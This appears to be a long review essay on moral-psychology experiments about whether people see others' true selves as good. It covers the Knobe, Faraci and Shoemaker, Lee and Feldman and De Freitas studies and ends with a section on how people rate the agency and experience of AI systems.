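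Ratings were slightly higher when intuition favoured the action than when careful thought did (3.44 and 3.18, d = 0.18). They were much lower for bad actions than for neutral ones (2.63 and 3.98, d = 0.91). The second difference was about five times as large as the first. The preference for intuition appeared when the option favoured by careful thought came first (d = 0.29), but not reliably when the option favoured by intuition came first (d = 0.06).

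Participants also chose what revealed the person's true preference. In the neutral stories, an estimated 54.5% chose the gut and 42.5% the head, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = .30). Nearly 60% chose the gut in the stories about coffee and sandwiches, but answers were almost evenly split in those about recommending a product or changing a supplier. Knobe's claim about most people is therefore stronger than these results support. Still, participants should have favoured the head if they equated the true self with reflection, and they didn't.

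In the moral stories, participants' answers reversed depending on which side was bad. When the gut favoured the bad action, 51% said the head revealed the person's true preference and 15% said the gut did. When the head favoured the bad action, 46% chose the gut and 15% chose the head. This reversal strongly supports the idea that people side with whatever is good. But most people don't steal, so participants would have given the same answers if they had guessed that the person shared the usual preference.

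People seem largely unaware that they make such judgements. The supplementary materials also describe a survey in which 200 people considered what reveals someone's true preference in a moral decision. Fifty-six per cent chose gut instinct, 30% chose careful thought, and only 11.5% chose whatever is good or right.

These experiments don't test second-order desires directly. Someone can conclude on reflection that B is the sensible choice and still be happy to love A, whereas Sandra wishes she didn't love it. In the stories, a gut feeling conflicts with a reasoned judgment, so they can't show whether adding Sandra's wish would make the love of A seem less a part of the person.

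### What follows for praise and blame

If Knobe is right about all three Sandras, people can include a desire in her true self even when she rejects it, whether the desire is good or neutral. Her rejection might still make a difference in some cases. To show that it never does, Knobe would have to keep the desire the same and vary Sandra's attitude to it. Frankfurt's willing addict provides the comparison. If only the badness of heroin mattered, a craving that Sandra was delighted to have should seem just as foreign to her as one she hated.

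Knobe's argument is also only about the true self. It would show that second-order desires are irrelevant to praise and blame only if praise and blame depended on the true self alone. The reluctant helper is a reason to doubt that they do. On Knobe's view, the helper's sympathy is part of his true self even though he rejects it, so he should have received full praise, but he received less. Either praise depends on something else as well, or rejecting a good impulse makes it seem less truly one's own. In both cases, second-order desires affect praise, provided that readers were responding to the helper's wish and not to a suspicion that he regretted the gift.

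A defender of the good-true-self view could reply that wishing to be less sympathetic is a bad wish. Readers may praise the helper less because they have learned something unattractive about him, without thinking that he disowns his sympathy. The wrongdoer who dislikes his temper has a good wish, and readers may blame him less because of it. On this account, second-order desires affect praise and blame only because they can be good or bad, like any other desire.

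Researchers could test this by giving the helper a good reason to reject his sympathy. Suppose a father keeps giving away money that his children need, and wishes for their sake that he were less easily moved. Readers may think less of his latest gift simply because it comes at his children's expense, so he should be compared with a father who gives away the same money but is content to be so easily moved. If readers discount any impulse that the agent rejects, they should praise the first father's gift less than the second's. If they are only reacting to an unattractive wish, they should not praise it less, because the first father's wish is for his children's sake.

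Knobe's speculation about a correlation also gives some support to the explanation he rejects. If people usually reject their bad impulses and welcome their good ones, a reader who knows this can reasonably assume that the furious Jack dislikes his temper and that the generous Jack is content with his sympathy. Readers might first judge whether an impulse is good and then infer what the agent thinks of it. Goodness and second-order desires would then be parts of the same explanation, and learning what Jack actually thinks of his impulse could still change how much readers praise or blame him.

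## The view that people give the benefit of the doubt

If Jack smashes the car window in a rage, readers can put some of the blame on the rage, but if he smashes it calmly, they can blame only Jack. Faraci and Shoemaker think this difference may account for much of the evidence that people believe in good true selves. They propose that people separate a bad act from the agent's true self if something outside his agency readily explains it, at least in part, and otherwise take the act to be his own. Most people know what it is like to behave badly because of stress or exhaustion, and they may make the same excuse for others.

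The proposal grew out of research on another possible excuse, a bad upbringing.

### JoJo, Huck and the four Toms

The philosopher Susan Wolf invented the story of JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father and, as an adult, has people tortured on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of person. Wolf thought people would intuitively not hold JoJo responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. But when Faraci and Shoemaker asked people how blameworthy JoJo was for torturing a peasant, the average rating was about 5 out of 7, compared with about 6 for a torturer without such a childhood.

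JoJo has exactly the desires he wants to have, so readers who blame him less can't be doing so because he rejects those desires. This suggests that people sometimes reduce blame even when they know the agent's second-order desires are bad. It doesn't refute Pizarro and colleagues, whose explanation is about overwhelming impulses.

Huckleberry Finn is JoJo's counterpart among people who do good. He has been taught that helping a slave escape is wrong, and he helps Jim anyway. *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) uses four stories about a white man named Tom to compare the two kinds of case. In all four, Tom is a proud racist who believes he has a moral obligation to humiliate non-white people. In two of them, he grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone equally, and chose racism as an adult. In the other two, he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, learned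 racism there, and embraced it as an adult.

At 25, Tom moves to another town and sees a black man who has fallen. He either spits on the man, in keeping with his beliefs, or helps him up despite them. Between 83 and 85 people read each story and rated, from 1 to 7, how much blame or praise Tom deserved.

| Tom's upbringing | Blame for spitting | Praise for helping |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, learned respect | 6.68 | 4.28 |
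| Bayou, learned racism | 5.40 | 5.40 |

The racist upbringing lowered blame by 1.28 points (d = 1.01) and raised praise by 1.12 (d = 0.65). The rise in praise is surprising because if Tom deserves less blame for not knowing that spitting is wrong, he would seem to deserve less praise for not knowing that helping is right. Shoemaker wrote in a post for Oxford University Press (2015) that he and Faraci had tested cases like JoJo's and Huck's several times, and that moral ignorance never reduced praise and increased it in only some of the studies.

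### The difficulty hypothesis

Faraci and Shoemaker first explained both changes by how hard it is for someone with Tom's upbringing to see what he ought to do. According to their difficulty hypothesis, people blame the Tom from the bayou less for spitting because it would have been hard for him to see that he shouldn't, and praise him more for helping because he saw that he should even though that was hard for him. On a single scale from complete blame to complete praise, his upbringing moves him towards praise in both cases.

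Tom's difficulty lies in perception, not in resisting a temptation to be cruel. Faraci and Shoemaker compare him to someone looking at the well-known drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. A person who has heard since childhood that it is only a duck will find it hard to see the rabbit, and we are impressed if someone else with the same training spots it at once.

Faraci and Shoemaker had some evidence that the problem is more than a lack of information. In one version of JoJo's story, he later encounters other moral views and rejects them, but readers blamed him about as much as they blamed the original JoJo. The researchers concluded that an upbringing like his could make it hard to appreciate the alternatives even after hearing about them.

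Later research on praise supports a similar idea. In *Good deeds and hard knocks*, Robbins, Alvear and Litton (2021) varied how much a good person had suffered in childhood. In their first study, 348 people read about Jane, who regularly helps strangers, and rated how much praise she deserved from 0 to 6. The average was 3.96 if her parents had abused and neglected her, 3.36 if they had been loving, and 3.72 if the story left out her childhood. Only the difference between the hard and happy childhoods was reliable, and a second study with 400 people found it again. In a third study, 226 people read about John, who volunteers at a homeless shelter. They gave him more credit if he had suffered abuse throughout his childhood than if they knew nothing about his childhood (d = 0.53).

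Robbins and colleagues argue that people see a good deed as a greater achievement when the agent has had to overcome a handicap. People might also praise such deeds more because they see them as a sign of the agent's true self. Robbins gives this explanation for a different study, of 248 people, in an article published by the Association of American Universities. He says that when people with hard childhoods behave badly, others partly blame their environment, but when they behave well, others take it as a sign of who they are deep down. Either explanation could account for higher praise after a hard childhood, so that praise can't show which one is right.

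### Asking about Tom's true self

In 2014, Faraci and Shoemaker considered an explanation based on the true self and found no evidence for it. Both Toms embrace racism as adults, so they seemed to have the same true self. Indoctrination might even have made the bayou Tom's racism deeper.

They later had 307 people recruited online read the same four stories. Participants rated blame or praise, and also rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Tom's act expressed his true self. Blame was again lower with the racist upbringing, at 5.5 compared with 6.6. Praise was only slightly higher, at 4.9, and Faraci and Shoemaker treat it as roughly equal for the two upbringings.

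The true-self ratings followed the same pattern. Participants thought spitting expressed Tom's true self less if he had grown up with racism, but they did not think this about helping (F = 4.4, p < .05, for the difference between the two effects). Faraci and Shoemaker had thought their stories strongly implied that both Toms had the same true self, but participants evidently disagreed.

From a mediation analysis, they conclude that people's judgements of blame and praise show this pattern because their judgements of the true self do, but this is a stronger conclusion than the figures support. The effect they wanted to explain fell from 0.54 to 0.42 when they held the true-self ratings constant. Beliefs about the true self therefore accounted statistically for about 0.12, or 22% of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21, or 7% to 39%.

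The difficulty of seeing what is right could explain some of the rest. In *Blame Mitigation*, Daigle and Demaree-Cotton report two studies in which people reduced their blame of an agent, partly because of judgements about his true self and partly because they thought he was less able to tell right from wrong. When people tried to justify their judgements, only his reduced ability to tell right from wrong played a distinctive role.

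People may also think that Tom had no say in becoming a racist. Gill and Cerce (2017), in *He never willed to have the will he has*, distinguish the freedom to choose what to do from the freedom to shape one's character. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they point out that people usually see violent criminals as perfectly able to make choices. A story about a criminal's unfortunate life can still reduce blame, because it suggests that he didn't choose to become who he is. A reader who thinks this about Tom can believe that the spitting fully expresses his true self and still blame him less for it.

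Faraci and Shoemaker now treat difficulty as part of the benefit-of-the-doubt view. Tom's upbringing is a cause outside his present agency, but only a partial one. Readers wouldn't blame him at all if they thought it had turned him into a brainwashed automaton. They think it only made the right choice harder to see, so they attribute the spitting to him somewhat less. When he helps, readers have less reason to look for an outside cause because mistaken praise does less harm than mistaken blame, as Anderson and colleagues also argued.

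### The case against the good-true-self view

On the good-true-self view, readers see the spitting as foreign to the Tom from the bayou because spitting on someone is bad. But the Tom from New Orleans does the same thing, and readers gave him nearly the maximum blame. Something other than the badness of the act must explain the difference, and Faraci and Shoemaker suggest it is the excuse that the bayou Tom's upbringing gives him.

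Faraci and Shoemaker also compare the two stories in which Tom grew up in New Orleans. He received 6.68 points of blame for spitting and 4.28 points of praise for helping. They argue that praise should have been higher than blame if people generally see good acts as more expressive of the true self than bad ones. Participants in the new study also saw the spitting as more expressive of Tom's true self than the helping (F = 26.1, p < .001).

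A defender of the good-true-self view could reply that spitting on a fallen man is much worse than helping him up is good. Faraci and Shoemaker admit they can't rule this out. They also doubt that asking people to compare the two acts would settle it, since they wouldn't trust even their own judgement as professional ethicists.

In *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle matched bad acts with good ones that people had rated as equally extreme. For example, setting fire to one's house for the insurance money scored 4.53 out of 5 for badness, and paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction scored 4.53 for goodness. In another set of stories, they changed only the verb, so that Tracy either stole from a children's charity or donated to it.

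Even when the acts were matched, blame tended to be stronger than praise. The difference averaged d = 0.34 across seven samples (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), but varied a good deal among them. When each participant rated only blame or only praise for the last set of stories, blame averaged 5.84 out of 7 and praise 5.10. When participants answered a mixture of questions, blame and praise did not reliably differ.

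This general tendency could explain part of the result for the Tom from New Orleans, but probably not much of it. His blame and praise scores in 2014 differed by about 1.7 standard deviations, five times the average difference that Guglielmo and Malle found. The comparison is rough because their participants judged single sentences rather than stories about a racist. Still, most of the difference must have another cause, perhaps that the spitting was more extreme than the helping.

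Another possible source is that the helpful Tom isn't a true counterpart of the one who spits. Both are proud racists, but the Tom who spits acts on his beliefs, while the helpful Tom acts against his and, readers learn, would usually have spat on the man. Readers could easily conclude that the help was out of character and didn't express his true self, without having any general view about good and bad acts.

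A reviewer of the paper pointed out a related gap. The Tom from New Orleans who spits has rejected his upbringing and acts on his own convictions, but no story describes a Tom who grew up with racism, came to believe in equality, and helps the man for that reason. Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that adding this story would have changed much. They didn't specify why the helpful Toms decided to help, so some readers may already have imagined such a change of heart. But they agree that future studies should include it. If this Tom were praised nearly as much as his counterpart was blamed, most of the difference they cite against the good-true-self view would disappear.

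Their other objection uses the side-effect effect and the chairman whose harm to the environment most people call intentional. Faraci and Shoemaker argue that if people thought the chairman was good deep down, they should be less willing to attribute the harm to him. They also see no reason to think that an unspecified amount of harm to the environment is worse than an unspecified amount of help is good. On the benefit-of-the-doubt view, people aren't lenient with the chairman because nothing outside him explains his indifference, and the obvious explanation is that he is selfish.

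This objection is weaker than the one based on the Toms. Surveys about the chairman asked whether he acted intentionally, not about his true self. People can agree that Tom spat on the man intentionally and still disagree about what the act reveals about him. The benefit-of-the-doubt view also explains only half of the effect. Nothing outside the chairman explains why he went ahead with the helpful programme either, yet people deny that he helped intentionally.

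### What counts as an outside cause

A commentator in Cognition and Culture's discussion of the true self describes a seminary student who hurries past a man who needs help. The student would have stopped if he had been relaxed, so it seems natural to say that the situation caused his callousness. But this could mean either that the cause lay outside his body or only that it lay outside his true self.

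Faraci and Shoemaker count Jack's rage as an outside cause, even though it is inside his body, because rage can feel like an alien force that takes over a person's agency. But if readers see the rage as alien only because they have already decided that it isn't part of Jack's true self, the explanation is circular. It would amount to saying that people separate a bad act from the true self when its cause isn't part of the true self. Tom's upbringing avoids this problem because readers can see that it happened to him before they decide anything about his true self.

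People must also choose which causes to treat as excuses. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that, in the experiment about Mark, conservatives saw his attraction to men as an unruly emotion that had taken him over, and that liberals saw his religious beliefs as something he couldn't escape because of his upbringing. Both groups could have used either excuse, and each apparently chose the one that excused the side of Mark it disapproved of. Similarly, Jack's sympathy overwhelms him as much as his rage does, but readers don't treat it as a reason to praise him less.

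Judgements of goodness therefore also matter on the benefit-of-the-doubt view, because they determine when people look for an excuse. This view differs from the good-true-self view mainly on what happens when people find no excuse.

### Why people are lenient

Faraci and Shoemaker offer several explanations of why people give the benefit of the doubt. People may believe that others are good deep down and abandon this belief only when they can't find an excuse for a bad act. In that case, the good-true-self view would only need to be amended. Faraci and Shoemaker doubt this but don't rule it out. Alternatively, the person judging may be kind and look for an excuse before condemning a stranger, without assuming anything about what the stranger is like. People might also be lenient only towards members of their own group.

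Researchers could compare the first two explanations by measuring how good participants think people are deep down and how forgiving the participants are themselves. If the leniency comes from participants' own forgiving nature, more forgiving participants should excuse the Tom from the bayou more readily, even when they have a low opinion of human nature.

To check whether people are lenient only as observers, Faraci and Shoemaker suggest asking them to imagine being the fallen man, knowing how Tom grew up, and to rate how angry they would be. They think Tom's upbringing might then make no difference. But they acknowledge that victims can react disproportionately, so these ratings wouldn't necessarily be a better measure of what Tom deserves.

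Faraci and Shoemaker end their paper by criticising how researchers, themselves included, ask about blame. A person may feel contempt for someone who is often amused by injustice, which is a judgement of character. A chess coach may criticise a good player for a foolish move, which is a judgement of his decision. Colleagues may be angry at a department chair who ignores the women in a meeting, because he shows them too little regard. A single rating of "blameworthiness" could reflect any of these kinds of blame. Readers may think, for instance, that the Tom from the bayou shows just as little regard for the fallen man but had more excuse for his poor judgement. Faraci and Shoemaker recommend asking about character, judgement and regard separately, or asking which emotion would be appropriate.

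### A test with and without an excuse

A better test of the benefit-of-the-doubt view would compare a bad act without an outside cause to the same act with one. It would also need good acts as extreme as the bad ones. The test could start with Guglielmo and Malle's stories about Tracy and the children's charity. Half of the participants would read only that she stole from the charity or donated to it. The other half would also learn that she had just started taking a medicine that makes people act on impulses they would normally resist. All participants would then rate how much the act expressed her true self.

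| | If people see the true self as good | If people give the benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing, no outside cause | expresses her less than donating does | expresses her as much as donating does |
| Stealing, with the medicine | expresses her less than donating does | expresses her less than donating does |

Another version could test the role of second-order desires. Suppose Tracy steals while taking the medicine and is glad to have the impulse. If readers discount only impulses that the agent rejects, they should blame her fully. If they give her the benefit of the doubt, they should still blame her less than a thief who isn't taking the medicine, because the medicine could still excuse her. The results for JoJo make the second outcome more plausible, since readers blamed him less even though he welcomed his desires.

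Newman and colleagues' true-self ratings for Jack and similar characters already resemble the right-hand column, because bad acts scored clearly lower than good ones only when the characters acted on an overwhelming emotion. But the researchers didn't match the acts for how good or bad they were, and readers may not think of rage as an outside cause. Tracy's medicine would be a clearer case, because it comes from outside her regardless of what readers think of her true self.

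## How widely the assumption of goodness is held

Most of the experiments described so far asked American students or online workers about invented strangers. The belief that people are good deep down might be limited to Americans, to trusting people, or to judgements about strangers whom nobody has a reason to hate. Researchers have tested several of these possibilities, but nearly all of their evidence concerns the true self, so it bears only indirectly on whether people everywhere assume that an angry man would rather not be angry.

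### Repeating the original studies

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Shuk Ching Lee and Gilad Feldman repeated the first two of the 2014 studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe. Their paper is a Registered Report, so reviewers approved the plan before they collected any data. They recruited 803 Americans online, each of whom took part in both repeated studies. The original studies had 130 and 201 participants.

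In the first study, participants read about twelve people who had changed: four for the better, four for the worse and four in neutral ways, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer. For each change, they chose whether it came from the person's true self, from the "surface self" (what the person had learned from society or others) or from neither. They also rated how true the person was now being to the deepest part of their being.

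| Change | Attributed to the true self | True to the deepest self (nine-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| For the better | 68% | 6.81 |
| For the worse | 54% | 5.23 |
| Neutral | 37% | 5.74 |

The original finding held, but the effect was smaller. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that the kind of change accounts for, was 0.20 for the choices and 0.22 for the ratings, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 in the original study.

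Participants attributed more than half of the changes for the worse to the true self. People see the true self more readily in good changes, but they don't usually deny that it is there in bad ones. The results also varied widely between stories. In the story about alcoholism, 65% saw the true self in the change for the better and 35% in the change for the worse. In one about a boss, the figures were 44% and 59%, the opposite of what the good-true-self view predicts. The ratings for that story, however, slightly favoured the improvement.

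Lee and Feldman also had participants rate the true self and the surface self on separate scales from 0 to 100. Good changes again scored higher than bad ones for the true self (68.4 and 54.9), but the scores for the surface self were almost identical (47.4 and 47.6). This is weak evidence against the benefit-of-the-doubt view, because if participants attributed bad changes to outside influences, they should have seen more of society's influence in bad changes than in good ones. But the surface-self question left out stress, illness and other common excuses.

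The second study used changes that liberals or conservatives would approve of, such as an atheist becoming religious or someone who denied global warming coming to support the environment. Liberals saw the true self more in the liberal changes than in the conservative ones (6.11 versus 4.89 on a nine-point scale), and conservatives saw it more in the conservative changes (6.63 versus 5.57). The effect was larger than in the original study (partial eta squared of 0.35 versus 0.04). One reason may be that the original study made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", while Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent and left those people out of this comparison.

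### General beliefs and particular judgements

At the end of the study, Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate how good and how bad the true self is, on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated the average person's true self 71.8 for goodness and 27.2 for badness. They rated their own true selves even more favorably, at 82.8 and 15.0.

If this general belief produces judgements about particular people, those who hold it more strongly should attribute more good changes and fewer bad ones to the true self. They did, but only slightly. Most of the correlations were between 0.08 and 0.28 in size, and a few were too small to distinguish from zero. Even at 0.28, the belief accounts for only about 8% of the variation in people's ratings.

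The published averages and correlations allow a rough estimate of how much the belief matters. On the nine-point scale, good changes scored 1.58 points higher than bad ones. If the relationship is linear, someone who rated the average person's true self only 50 for goodness would still show a difference of about 0.8, so about half of the effect would remain in people who don't profess the belief.

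Weak correlations don't show that the belief has no influence. Nearly everyone believes that fire burns, so differences in how firmly people believe it would hardly predict who keeps their hands out of the flames. Single questions are also imprecise, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. And people asked about human nature in general may answer from their religion or the news, but use a different assumption when they read about a particular person. Still, the results make it risky to treat what people say about human nature as a measure of the assumption behind their judgements. Participants' views of how well a change fit social norms predicted their ratings about as well as their stated beliefs did.

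### People who expect the worst

Misanthropes seem the most likely exception to the assumption of goodness. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018) identified them by their agreement with five statements about other people, such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". In one experiment, 262 Americans read about six people who had either all improved or all got worse. Omar, for example, used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. Some participants predicted whether he would return to his old behaviour, and others rated how far he was now being true to his deepest self.

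The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected improved characters to relapse (p = .001). But misanthropy did not detectably affect how much more they attributed improvements than deteriorations to the true self (p = .88). Even those who scored above 5 out of 7 for misanthropy gave improvements an average of 5.92 on the nine-point scale and deteriorations 4.10.

People can hold both beliefs because a prediction is about which of a person's desires will win, while a belief about the true self is about which desire is really the person's own. For example, someone can predict that Frankfurt's unwilling addict will take the drug and still side with the part of him that hates it. De Freitas and colleagues describe misanthropes similarly, as people who expect others to give in to worldly temptations and not live up to the goodness inside them.

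The evidence for this account is limited, because the comparison among the most misanthropic involved only 39 people and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of misanthropy. The statements are also about trust, and someone can agree that strangers will take advantage of you without doubting that they are good deep down. The experiment therefore shows that people who expect bad conduct still assume good true selves, but it is weaker evidence about people who think human nature itself is rotten. The correlations in the 2025 study suggest that the assumption would be weaker in these people, though not absent.

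A second experiment used the stories about the wavering assassin and robber. Participants who were more misanthropic thought the crime more likely, but judged weakness of will no differently from other participants. De Freitas and colleagues treat these judgements as an indirect sign that misanthropes believe in good true selves. That inference is a stretch, because beliefs about the true self explained little of the difference in the original experiment on weakness of will.

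### Four countries

Americans tend to describe themselves by what makes them unique, while people in many other countries pay more attention to their relationships and roles. Psychologists call these cultures independent and interdependent. De Freitas and colleagues gave the stories from the first 2014 study to people in the United States and three interdependent countries. They first asked everyone to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am", and, as expected, the Americans described themselves in the most independent terms.

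| Country | Participants analysed | Good changes attributed to the true self (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 119 | 2.51 |
| Russia | 126 | 2.15 |
| Singapore | 102 | 1.77 |
| Colombia | 204 | 1.68 |

In every country, people saw the true self more in good changes than in bad ones, and the size of the difference did not reliably vary between countries (p = .82 for the choices and .78 for the ratings). Colombia is mainly Catholic, and Buddhists and Taoists are the largest group in Singapore, so the belief can't depend on a Protestant upbringing.

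The countries differed in how often people mentioned the true self at all. Even when a change was good, Colombians and Singaporeans attributed it to the true self less than half the time. They may have found the true self a less natural explanation of behaviour, while still associating it with goodness when they used it.

All participants outside the United States came from universities, and 40% of those in Singapore failed an attention check. *Nina Strohminger's response* accepts that nobody has shown the belief to be universal and that rural populations may differ, but notes that earlier research on how cultures see the self also relied on educated people and still found differences between East and West.

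### Children

In *Who am I?*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared adults with children aged 8 to 10. In their first experiment, 62 children at a museum pointed to one of five stick figures of increasing size to show how much a person would change if one of their beliefs changed. Like adults, the children thought a person would change more by giving up a widely shared moral belief, such as that hitting is wrong, than by changing their mind on a disputed question, such as whether it is wrong to tell a kind lie.

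A second experiment compared people who lose a good moral belief with people who gain one. Adults thought the loss would change someone more. Children did not, so they seem to see morality as central to who a person is before they see goodness as central. This counts against the idea that the belief in good true selves comes simply from a general habit of attributing essences, because that habit appears early in childhood.

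The adults' answers also have a more ordinary explanation. Heiphetz and colleagues could account for them statistically by how much the adults thought each change would affect the person's friendships. Someone who comes to approve of hitting people will probably lose friends, whatever he is like deep down. With stories like those used in 2014, Lefebvre and Krettenauer found that people across age groups tend to see the true self as moral. Children may answer differently when the question is about how much someone has changed.

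A long-term study by Gertrud Nunner-Winkler, which Heiphetz and colleagues also describe, comes closer to second-order desires. She told participants about a wrongdoer and asked how he would feel afterwards. At the ages of 4 and 6, most said he would feel good, but at 17 and 22 most said he would feel bad. A feeling after the act is closer to regret than to a wish about an impulse, and Nunner-Winkler thought the participants were reporting how they themselves would feel. Still, if young children expect a wrongdoer to be pleased with himself, adults probably learned to make their charitable assumption about Jack's temper.

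### Members of rival groups

Two months after the San Bernardino shootings, an Islamist attack in California, De Freitas and Mina Cikara had 613 Americans read about men with either Arab-sounding or traditionally American names. According to Pacific Standard's *Belief in a Noble 'True Self' May Help Heal Our Divisions*, participants tended equally to see the true self in good behaviour, whichever kind of name the man had. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people see members of other groups as mostly bad but not "rotten to the core".

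A name only mildly marks someone as an outsider, and the stories were about individual men. De Freitas and colleagues note that people often attribute a bad essence to a whole category, such as Arab immigrants, but a good one to a particular member of it.

By default, people are much less charitable about what their rivals currently think and intend. *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta perceptions* describes a survey in which Democrats and Republicans thought the other party dehumanised them 186% more than it really did. It also cites research showing that people generally attribute overly negative intentions to members of other groups. People can revise these beliefs when they learn the truth.

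Strohminger reports that people became less hostile toward outsiders when encouraged to focus on the outsiders' true selves. She takes this as a sign that even racists may concede that the people they hate are good deep down. But if people already assumed this, it is odd that a reminder made a difference. They may hold the belief without using it until something brings it to mind.

### Oneself and the average person

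In everyday matters, people think much better of their own morals than of other people's. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, had Americans rate themselves and the average person on thirty traits. On a seven-point scale, they gave themselves 5.93 for honesty and the average person 4.44. Part of this gap can be reasonable, since people know less about others and may cautiously rate them near the middle. Tappin and McKay therefore estimated how participants should have rated themselves if they had sensibly inferred other people's traits from their own. By this measure, 90% of the 270 people in the main analysis exaggerated their own morality.

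The table below puts the ratings of true selves and these ratings of traits on the same scale, from 0 to 100. Its first row averages five traits: honest, trustworthy, fair, respectful and principled.

| | Oneself | Average person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral traits (Tappin and McKay) | 82 | 57 | 25 |
| Goodness of the true self (Lee and Feldman) | 83 | 72 | 11 |

The two studies asked different people different questions, so the comparison is rough. But people seem to think that they themselves are about as good in daily life as they are deep down, and that others are considerably better deep down than in daily life. If so, the favourable assumption about others is mainly about a goodness that people don't expect to see much of.

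Tappin and McKay cite research in which even violent criminals rated themselves as more moral than law-abiding citizens. They also suggest that people might underrate strangers' morals because trusting a dishonest person can do more harm than distrusting an honest one. Believing that a stranger is good deep down carries no such risk, as long as one still takes precautions.

### Good deeds by people with a bad record

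The two attitudes come into conflict when someone with a bad record does something good. In *Moral contamination*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) told 68 people about Leonard, who runs into a burning building "without thinking and completely on impulse" to save a child's kitten. Some read that he works for an organisation that helps homeless people, some read that he has raped and assaulted seven women, and some read nothing about his past. They all rated how moral the rescue was on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.46 for the charity worker, 6.22 for the unknown man and 5.44 for the rapist. In a repeat of the study with 247 people, the rapist's rating was again lower than the unknown man's (4.72 and 5.18).

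The first experiment happens to have the three versions that a cancellation test needs. The formula used earlier for Jack gives (6.22 − 5.44) / (6.46 − 5.44), or about 0.77, so readers treated the unknown man much as they treated the good one. This fits a favourable default, but the estimate is very imprecise because each version had about 23 readers. A charity worker is also less good than a serial rapist is bad, and the rescue itself gave readers a reason to think well of the unknown man.

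Readers marked Leonard down even when they didn't suspect a hidden motive. In another experiment, 84% of those who read about the rapist said that he had no other reason for entering the building, and the difference remained when Protzko and Schooler left out everyone who suspected another.

They then varied both the record and the good deed in an experiment with 1,512 people. The worse the man's record, the less credit he got for giving a homeless man a penny, holding a door open for an elderly woman or chasing a purse-snatcher. His record made no reliable difference when he pulled a child out of the way of a car, and every group's average rating for that was above 6.2 out of 7. Talking in the theatre never reduced his credit, but a habit of sticking up his middle finger behind people's backs was enough to make the gift of a penny seem less good.

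If readers believed that Leonard was good deep down, they should have seen the impulsive rescue as an expression of his true self and given him full credit. Perhaps his crimes convinced them that he wasn't, but it is more likely that praise depends on what readers think of the whole person, faults included, as well as on his true self. Even a rude gesture reduced the credit for a good deed, and hardly anyone would conclude from such a gesture that a man is evil at heart. Protzko and Schooler didn't ask about Leonard's true self, or whether he was glad to have had the impulse.

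Omar also has a bad record in the version where he used to mistreat minorities, and people tended to see his improvement as a sign of who he really is. But Omar has stopped behaving badly, whereas nothing suggests that Leonard has reformed. Readers may be much more generous about bad behaviour that has ended than about bad behaviour that could continue.

In an experiment with 206 people, about half read about a man who angrily shoved a child and broke the child's arm, and the rest read about an accidental collision. Those who read about the shove blamed the man about equally whether he volunteered at a homeless shelter, had a history of rape or had no known past. But they expected the volunteer to be less likely to do it again (60%) than the unknown man (79%) or the rapist (87%). They also rated how bad a person he was on a seven-point scale, and the averages were 5.1 for the volunteer, 5.7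 for the unknown man and 6.8 for the rapist. The unknown man was therefore closer to the rapist on expected behavior but closer to the volunteer on character.

### What makes people give the assumption up

The most reliable way to remove the assumption of goodness is to state directly that a person is evil. Participants who read that John was fundamentally evil rated his true self near the evil end of the scale, and Strohminger agrees that people will accept an evil true self when a story specifies one. Describing a person's behavior is less effective. People can expect Omar to relapse, or know that he used to mistreat minorities, and still see his improvement as truly his.

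It is unclear whether people ever conclude for themselves that someone is bad deep down. Strohminger suggests they might do so with psychopaths, and says some groups may be so hated that others see them as bad through and through. She is more doubtful about demons, since people attribute good essences even to things that aren't human. Leonard's story would be a good test because it describes terrible crimes but leaves open what he is like deep down. If readers still thought part of him was drawn towards the good, that would suggest that bad conduct alone can't remove the assumption.

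## What people assume about the motives of machines

People can assume that a machine has good motives only if they think it can have motives. Someone who believes that a robot wants nothing has no reason to wonder whether it approves of its own impulses.

People readily describe things as if they had motives. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, recall a 1944 experiment in which people watched an animation of moving shapes and spontaneously described one as a bully. But people can call a shape a bully without believing that it wanted to hurt anyone, so researchers have to find out how literally they mean such descriptions.

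### What people think machines are capable of

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 American adults about 26 entities. Fourteen were AI systems, including ChatGPT, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. The other twelve included a rock, a river, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of thirteen entities and answered questions about them on scales from 0 to 100.

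Two questions measured agency: how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. Two more measured experience, with ratings of how far it can feel pain and pleasure. Another two measured moral agency, based on how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

| | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
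|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero) | 94 |
| Experience | 5 (Roomba) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (a self-driving Tesla) | 94 |

Participants rated several of the AI systems as having about as much agency as a chicken, but they rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock.

None of these questions was about wanting. People can say that a chess program works towards a goal without thinking it would be disappointed to lose. The question about self-control comes closest to second-order desires, because people usually exercise self-control when they have a desire they would rather not act on. The low agency scores suggest that people don't readily picture a machine resisting its own desires, but the researchers averaged this question with the one about planning.

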